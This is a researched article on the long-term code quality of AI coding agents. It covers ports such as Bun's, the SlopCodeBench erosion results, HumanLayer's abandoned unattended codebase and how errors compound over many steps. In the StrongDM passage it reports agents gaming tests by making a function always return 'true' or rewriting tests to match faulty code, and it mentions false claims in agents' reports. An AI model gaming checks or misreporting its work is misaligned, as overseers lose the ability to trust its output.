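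Ordinary feature work often lacks all three advantages. When the website founder asked Claude Code for an author dashboard, there was no earlier version to show how it should handle empty nicknames or unsafe links. New behaviour has no existing tests, and if the agent writes them, they may repeat its misunderstanding. A new feature can also change several parts of a program before anyone has settled how they should fit together. Engineer's Codex adds that only trial and error can answer some questions, such as how an interface should feel or whether a function needs to exist.

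In the founder's project, Claude Code struggled to convert the first catalogue page but quickly converted the other five once it had a finished example to copy.

Microsoft has used Copilot's coding agent for more varied work on its .NET runtime, the software that runs programs written in C# and related languages. According to Microsoft's records, the agent opened 878 pull requests over ten months, and the company merged 535. A summary by daily.dev gives a success rate of 67.9%, which presumably excludes pull requests that were still open. The rate was 84.7% for cleaning up or removing code but 54.5% for making it faster. The agent did well on mechanical tasks with clear limits and struggled with decisions about the program's design. Better setup instructions also raised the success rate from 41.7% to about 71%.

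### When the old program is an incomplete guide

Even a working original doesn't define everything a rewrite must do. Engineer's Codex warns that agents miss the behaviour that is hidden in the old system. Bun's port kept the visible logic of the line that registered a file, but didn't preserve Zig's behaviour of running such lines in every build.

Some of the requirements aren't in the code. Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, points out that other teams may depend on behaviour of an old system that the repository doesn't record. For example, another department's script might expect a particular wording in a program's error messages. A port that changed the wording could pass every test and still break that script. A smaller case of the same problem came up in METR's first trial, where a developer knew that one odd line had to stay because of old data.

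Agents can help where an old program has few tests. Turner (2026), in *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents*, describes an add-on for Claude Code that runs the old and new programs on identical inputs and compares the results, with an agreed tolerance for rounding. It then generates unusual inputs and plants deliberate errors in the code to see whether the tests catch them. If the tests miss a planted error, they are too weak to show that the versions match. The comparison still covers only inputs that the user or agent thinks of trying.

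### Code size, unsafe Rust and maintenance

Bun's code grew 46%, from about 535,000 lines of Zig to about 780,000 lines of Rust. Part of the increase may come from how the lines were counted, because Sumner leaves comments out of the Zig figure and doesn't say whether the Rust figure includes them. But the finished program became about 20% smaller on Linux and Windows, partly because of the port and partly because of later work.

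A more technical objection concerns safety, which was the reason for choosing Rust. Programmers can mark a block of Rust as "unsafe", which permits operations that the compiler can't check. Bun's code has about 13,000 such markers, covering roughly 27,000 lines, or under 4% of the code. But an error in an unsafe block can corrupt memory that the rest of the program uses. Sumner replies that 78% of the blocks are a single line, typically a call to a C library or a pointer from C++ code. He expects the number of blocks to fall as the team moves away from a literal translation, although Bun will always need some unsafe code because it depends on large C and C++ libraries. The team can now search for the risky places, which the old Zig code didn't mark.

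Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, is more critical of how Sumner works than of the translation. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, he recalls that Sumner had "beginner energy" when he joined the Zig community, taking on problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve and learning a great deal, but producing mediocre engineering. If Bun's faults came from haste, a new language would remove only some of them. Sumner doesn't blame Zig either. He attributes the faults to Bun's need to combine JavaScript's automatic memory management with manual management, which few programs do, and says his team was already testing for memory errors on every commit. Both explanations could be partly right, and we can't tell from a count of fixed bugs how much each accounts for.

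Maintenance is a harder question for GitHub than for Bun. Sumner argues that anyone who understood the Zig code can understand the Rust because the two look so alike, and the functions he prints side by side are nearly identical. GitHub said its port retained code quality, but Jovanović stresses that no human read all 800,000 lines. If the 128 pull requests contained all the new code, they averaged over 6,000 lines each, far more than a reviewer can examine closely. Neither account shows whether the code will stay easy to work on after agents have made many more changes.

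Some companies hope to do the same with much older software. Arie van Deursen's *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* responds to a Microsoft job advertisement that set the goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". Van Deursen admires the ambition but considers it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise a program of several million lines in months, and worries that boards in government and finance will believe it. Up to the merge, Bun's port went slightly faster than Microsoft's target. But Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself and could test the new one with over a million automatic checks, while a bank may have neither the original developers nor adequate tests.

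## How code quality holds up when agents make many changes

An agent can complete every task correctly and still leave code harder to change. For example, an agent asked to support a second file format could copy the code for the first and edit the copy, and every test would pass. But any later change to file handling then has to go into both copies, and if someone misses one, the two formats start to behave differently. After dozens of such shortcuts, a small request can take days or break something unrelated. Most benchmarks can't measure this because each task ends after one change.

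### Building on the agent's own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a series of changes to their own work. The benchmark has 36 problems, each with three to eight stages called checkpoints, or 196 checkpoints in all. The agent writes a program from scratch at the first checkpoint, then extends its existing code to meet new requirements at each later one. It can't see future requirements or its earlier conversations, so it has to work from the code alone.

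In one problem, the agent has to build a tool that searches source code. At first the tool only has to search Python files for text. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. If the agent builds assumptions about Python into the whole program, it has to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. Keeping each language's rules separate avoids these rewrites, because the agent can add rules for the new languages.

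The requirements describe what the program should do but not how to organise it. Agents never see the tests or their results. In that respect the benchmark is harsher than most real projects, where users usually report a bug before asking for the next feature.

Orlanski and colleagues score each checkpoint in three ways. The strict score requires the program to pass all the tests for the new checkpoint and every earlier one, so an early mistake lowers the score until the agent fixes it. The isolated score uses only the new tests, and the core score uses only the new tests for the main features, leaving out error handling and less obvious cases.

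### Erosion and verbosity

The benchmark also has two measures of code quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, such as needless checks for an empty list. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions:

mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

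Complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, which rises with each "if" or loop. Suppose a program has ten small functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines. Each has a mass of 4 × √16 = 16, for a total of 160. An eleventh function has a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, so its mass is 20 × √100 = 200. Erosion is the large function's share of the total mass, 200 ÷ 360, or 0.56. Splitting that function into several simple ones would reduce erosion to zero.

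Agents tended to add new logic to functions that were already large. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a 38-line main function that used a standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth checkpoint, the function had grown to 240 lines and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced the library with its own code, which had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options.

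### Results by model

None of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested got through a whole problem without failing a test. GPT-5.5 had the highest strict score, 14.8%, or 29 of 196 checkpoints. Erosion rose during 77% of attempts and verbosity during 75.5%.

Snorkel AI, which funds the benchmark, has a leaderboard called *SlopCode Bench* with results for newer models. The table combines the two sources and adds the averages for 473 human-led Python projects.

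| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 17.3% | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
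| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Human projects | – | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The newest models are better at the main features, but the best strict score has risen by only three checkpoints since GPT-5.5. Verbosity has improved the most, and GPT-6 Astra's code is now less verbose than the human average, but erosion shows no similar trend.

The Opus 5.5 result in the table is for medium reasoning effort. At a much higher setting, its erosion fell to 0.50 and its verbosity to 0.24, but its strict score also fell slightly, to 12.8%. Each checkpoint cost $4.17 instead of $0.99. The extra reasoning seems to have made the code tidier but not more correct.

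The comparison with human code is rough because the human projects weren't solutions to the same problems. Orlanski and colleagues also based some of the wasteful patterns in their verbosity measure on code they had seen agents write, so it may miss bad habits that are more common among people. Erosion grew about five times as fast per checkpoint in agents' code as it did between sampled commits in human projects, but a checkpoint adds a whole feature, while a commit may change a few lines. Erosion also rose in 53% of the human projects.

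### Does messy code make the next change fail?

So far, the benchmark gives little evidence that erosion makes later changes harder. Across all checkpoints, erosion had a correlation of −0.02 with the pass rate at the next checkpoint, which is practically zero, and 0.17 with the next checkpoint's cost. The number of lines of code predicted both better, with correlations of −0.21 and 0.50.

Agents passed the core tests at 65% of checkpoints at the start of problems and 36% at the end, while the average cost more than doubled. But the programs were also getting bigger, and the later requirements may be harder. Researchers could test how much of the decline comes from bad structure by giving some agents well-organised code at a late checkpoint and comparing them with agents that continue from their own code.

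One experiment also suggests that tidiness and correctness are largely separate. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average, but its strict score dropped from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the three models they tried, agents given such instructions started with cleaner code, but it mostly still got worse at later checkpoints.

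Eight checkpoints may be too few for the harm to appear. Gabriel Orlanski, who leads the project, told Snorkel AI that code can become so tangled that rewriting it takes less work than understanding it. The benchmark's programs may not have reached that point, but one company says its own code did.

### HumanLayer's unattended agents

HumanLayer is a small San Francisco company that makes tools for working with coding agents. In July 2025 it let agents write its software without anyone reading the code. Engineers call this a "lights-off" software factory. Based on the result, HumanLayer's co-founder Dex Horthy argues that such factories fail.

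Horthy (2026) writes in *Harness Engineering is not Enough* that after a few months of agents making many changes, a bug appears that the agent can't fix, even with careful prompting and research. An engineer then has to find it in a codebase nobody has read for three months, while the site is down and users are angry. Horthy thinks agents start to struggle with a codebase after about three to six months.

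According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy*, the experiment lasted three or four months and produced 30,000 to 40,000 lines of code. Four processes exchanged messages through several channels, governed by what Horthy calls an "insanely complicated state machine". HumanLayer eventually abandoned the whole codebase. Horthy's explanation is that agents copy the patterns they find in a repository, so each piece of bad code makes more bad code likely.

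This is one company's recollection, without a count of bugs or outages. The team also deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents could recover. A company that just wanted working software would have less reason to do that. The experiment also began before the models that changed many engineers' minds in late 2025. Horthy thinks newer models are much better at isolated problems but not at keeping a codebase healthy, though in June he said he couldn't prove it. He later ran six SlopCodeBench problems, and Claude Fable and GPT Sol each passed 10 of 30 checkpoints under strict scoring. He considers that sample too small to be conclusive.

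He blames how models are trained, because the problems caused by a bad design may take months to appear, too late to be a useful training signal. Others expect competition to solve this. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Soohoon Choi argues that simple code is cheaper to produce and maintain, so the companies whose models write it will win. The fall in verbosity fits that prediction, but the erosion scores don't yet support it.

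HumanLayer's engineers have gone back to reading the code, and they do more planning before the agent starts. For a large change, they first agree on what the product should do, often using a mock-up, and then on how the parts of the system will fit together. Next they settle what Dexter Horthy calls program design, which includes the main functions, their inputs and outputs, and which function calls which. Small changes still go straight to an agent. In Heavybit's *The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*, he estimates that this approach is two to three times as fast as simply prompting an agent, and two to three times as fast as a team whose quick work is later thrown away.

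Horthy gives no timings for this. The teams he describes feel 100 times faster but have to throw the code away after six months.

Leaving all the checking until the end can be slow. The interviewer, Joe Ruscio, describes two experienced founders who had Claude generate the setup for their servers in a day. They expected the review to take a day or two, but it took three weeks, and the version they kept was about a fifth of the original size.

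Horthy has a commercial interest in this argument. HumanLayer sold a shared workspace where teams review agents' plans and code, which they would hardly need if unattended agents worked well. According to AI Engineer's *Dex Horthy*, the company released its core software as open source in October 2026, and Factory, which makes coding agents, announced in November that it was buying HumanLayer. Horthy now works at Factory. But he used to advise people to read the plans and skip the code, so he is admitting that his earlier advice was wrong.

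### How small errors add up

In *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* (2026), Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, makes a more general argument against leaving agents alone for long. He objects to treating the step from 90% to 99% reliability as a gain of nine points, because it requires a tenfold cut in errors, from 100 to 10 per 1,000 steps. In his experience with high-integrity software, each tenfold cut is as hard as the one before.

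The reliability of each step matters because a long job has many steps. If each step succeeds with probability R, independently of the others, the chance that all n steps succeed is Rⁿ. For twenty steps, that chance is about 82% when R is 99% and about 12% when R is 90%.

| Reliability of each step | All 20 steps succeed | All 200 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | almost never |
| 99% | 82% | 13% |
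| 99.9% | 98% | 82% |

Gorman's R already allows for some checking. It depends on C, the chance that the model makes no error, and P, the chance that something catches an error before it spreads:

R = C + (1 − C) × P

If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and nothing checks its work, it has a 12% chance of completing twenty steps correctly. If checks catch nine in ten errors and the agent fixes them, the same model gets 99% of steps right and has an 82% chance of completing all twenty. Gorman doubts that most teams can afford checks good enough for very long jobs, and expects that keeping a person involved will be the most economical arrangement.

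### When the steps are not independent

An agent can make a mistake at step 3, see a test fail at step 18 and go back to fix it, but the formula treats any error not caught at the step where it occurs as permanent. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes Codex reading an application's logs, changing the code, restarting the application and testing it again, in runs that often last more than six hours. The agents that translated Bun similarly used compiler errors and failing tests to guide their work.

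Errors also tend to cluster. Suppose an agent gets every step right in nine jobs out of ten and every step wrong in the tenth. Its average reliability is 90% per step, and it completes 90% of twenty-step jobs, rather than the 12% it would complete if errors were independent. Real agents lie somewhere between these extremes. In METR's results, GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others of similar length, which suggests a good deal of clustering.

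If shortcuts degrade the code and make each step harder than the last, the agent becomes less reliable as the job goes on. An agent whose chance of getting a step right falls steadily from 99% on the first step to 90% on the twentieth has only a 32% chance of getting all twenty right.

The simple multiplication therefore overstates the harm from faults that a test will eventually expose, but it may understate the harm from poor design, which no test detects and can make later errors more likely.

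Gorman's claim that each tenfold cut in errors is equally hard also needs evidence from agents. METR's time horizon grew roughly 17-fold in the 15 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. If longer tasks just have more steps, Gorman's formula implies that errors per step fell about 17-fold. But METR's tasks mostly have clear goals and don't require the agent to keep working on its own code for months, so this progress may not extend to maintenance.

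### The case for safeguards

People who rely on agents for most of their code generally accept that it can decay. Their answer is to surround the agent with checks. In September 2026 Anthropic's Boris Cherny argued that production code should meet a higher standard when Claude writes it than when a person does. In a statement that Willison quotes, he lists what Anthropic uses:

- many lint rules, which automatically flag suspicious or untidy code
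- many ordinary tests, plus tests in which Claude tries out the whole product
- daily fuzzing with Claude's help
- automated reviews of code quality and security
- automated refactoring

Cherny, whose company sells the agent, acknowledges that without these checks a team can end up with messy code that is hard to maintain. He gives no figures on how well the checks work. In spring 2026, faults in Claude Code itself got past several kinds of tests and reviews.

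Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, divides safeguards into guides, which steer an agent before it acts, and sensors, which detect problems afterwards. Either kind can be an ordinary program or a model's judgement. Most items on Cherny's list are sensors. The tests and fuzzers look for wrong behaviour, and only the lint rules, code reviews and refactoring deal directly with code that works but is hard to change. The reviews and refactoring depend largely on a model's judgement. Horthy objects that a model able to recognise good design would probably have written it in the first place. That objection is too strong, since a second model caught most of the false claims in agents' reports, and finding a fault can be easier than avoiding it. But nobody has shown that model reviewers are equally good at spotting poor design.

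The security company StrongDM is the best-known counterexample to HumanLayer's experience. Its team of three engineers also began in July 2025, with a rule that no person would write or review the code. StrongDM reports that its agents didn't get far until it added tests, and that they then took shortcuts to pass them, such as making a function always return "true". An agent could also rewrite a test to match faulty code. The team therefore moved to broader scenarios that describe what a user should be able to do. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* reports that the team had working demonstrations by October. It also warns that if the software causes harm, there may be no person who examined the code or the tests.

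StrongDM's founders were encouraged by the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *The Software Factory* (Zero Shot Press) reports that long runs with that model began to "compound correctness rather than error", with late steps staying consistent with early ones. DocSpring's developer had a very different experience with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. StrongDM's better checks may explain why its factory lasted, but the two companies were also building different products. A demonstration after three months also doesn't show how easy the code will be to change after two years.

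Other companies still have people look at much of the code that agents write. At PostHog, which makes software for tracking how people use a product, agents write about 70% of pull requests, and people at least skim 80% or more of those. PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* argues that agents make poor design choices partly because they see only a written request, and that access to error logs, customer complaints and usage data could help them anticipate what the code will need to do next. This is plausible, because the quality of a design depends partly on what the code later has to do. However, PostHog is building a system of this kind, and it offers no comparison of agents with and without such data.

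Luu prefers heavy automated testing to human review. Such testing is good at catching wrong behaviour, but it can't by itself stop a program from becoming harder to change.

### Engineers who returned to writing code by hand

Some engineers have decided that checking an agent's work isn't enough. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes a senior engineer in Silicon Valley who switched entirely to Claude Code and guessed in January that a week's work now took two days. Months later, features he had generated with it had crashed his company's product twice, and his boss threatened to fire him if it happened again. He found the bugs hard to spot, and pressure to work faster made it easy to skip careful review. He now writes most code himself and uses models for narrow jobs such as tests and throwaway scripts.

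Claude Fable quickly fixed a difficult bug for a reader who had recently returned to programming from management. The reader spent several days reviewing the fix, which then passed a strict review by colleagues, but a week later they could barely explain it to their manager. They are returning to writing code by hand because reading the agent's code didn't give them the understanding they needed for later work.

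Neither the tests nor the erosion score would have detected that loss. Code can be clean and correct but still hard to change if nobody on the team knows why it works as it does. Florian Herrengt, whom Willison also quotes, imagines a team on its fourth attempt to fix the same bug. Someone asks the developer who built the feature where its data comes from, and the developer has to ask Claude.

Other readers reported good results. One had built several products with Claude Code since the start of the year, using Codex to review the work, and said they were all running well and a few were earning money. These were new projects, whereas a reader whose agent repeatedly broke things was working on complicated reinsurance software. In that reader's largest task, the agent's change worked for one case and broke all the others.
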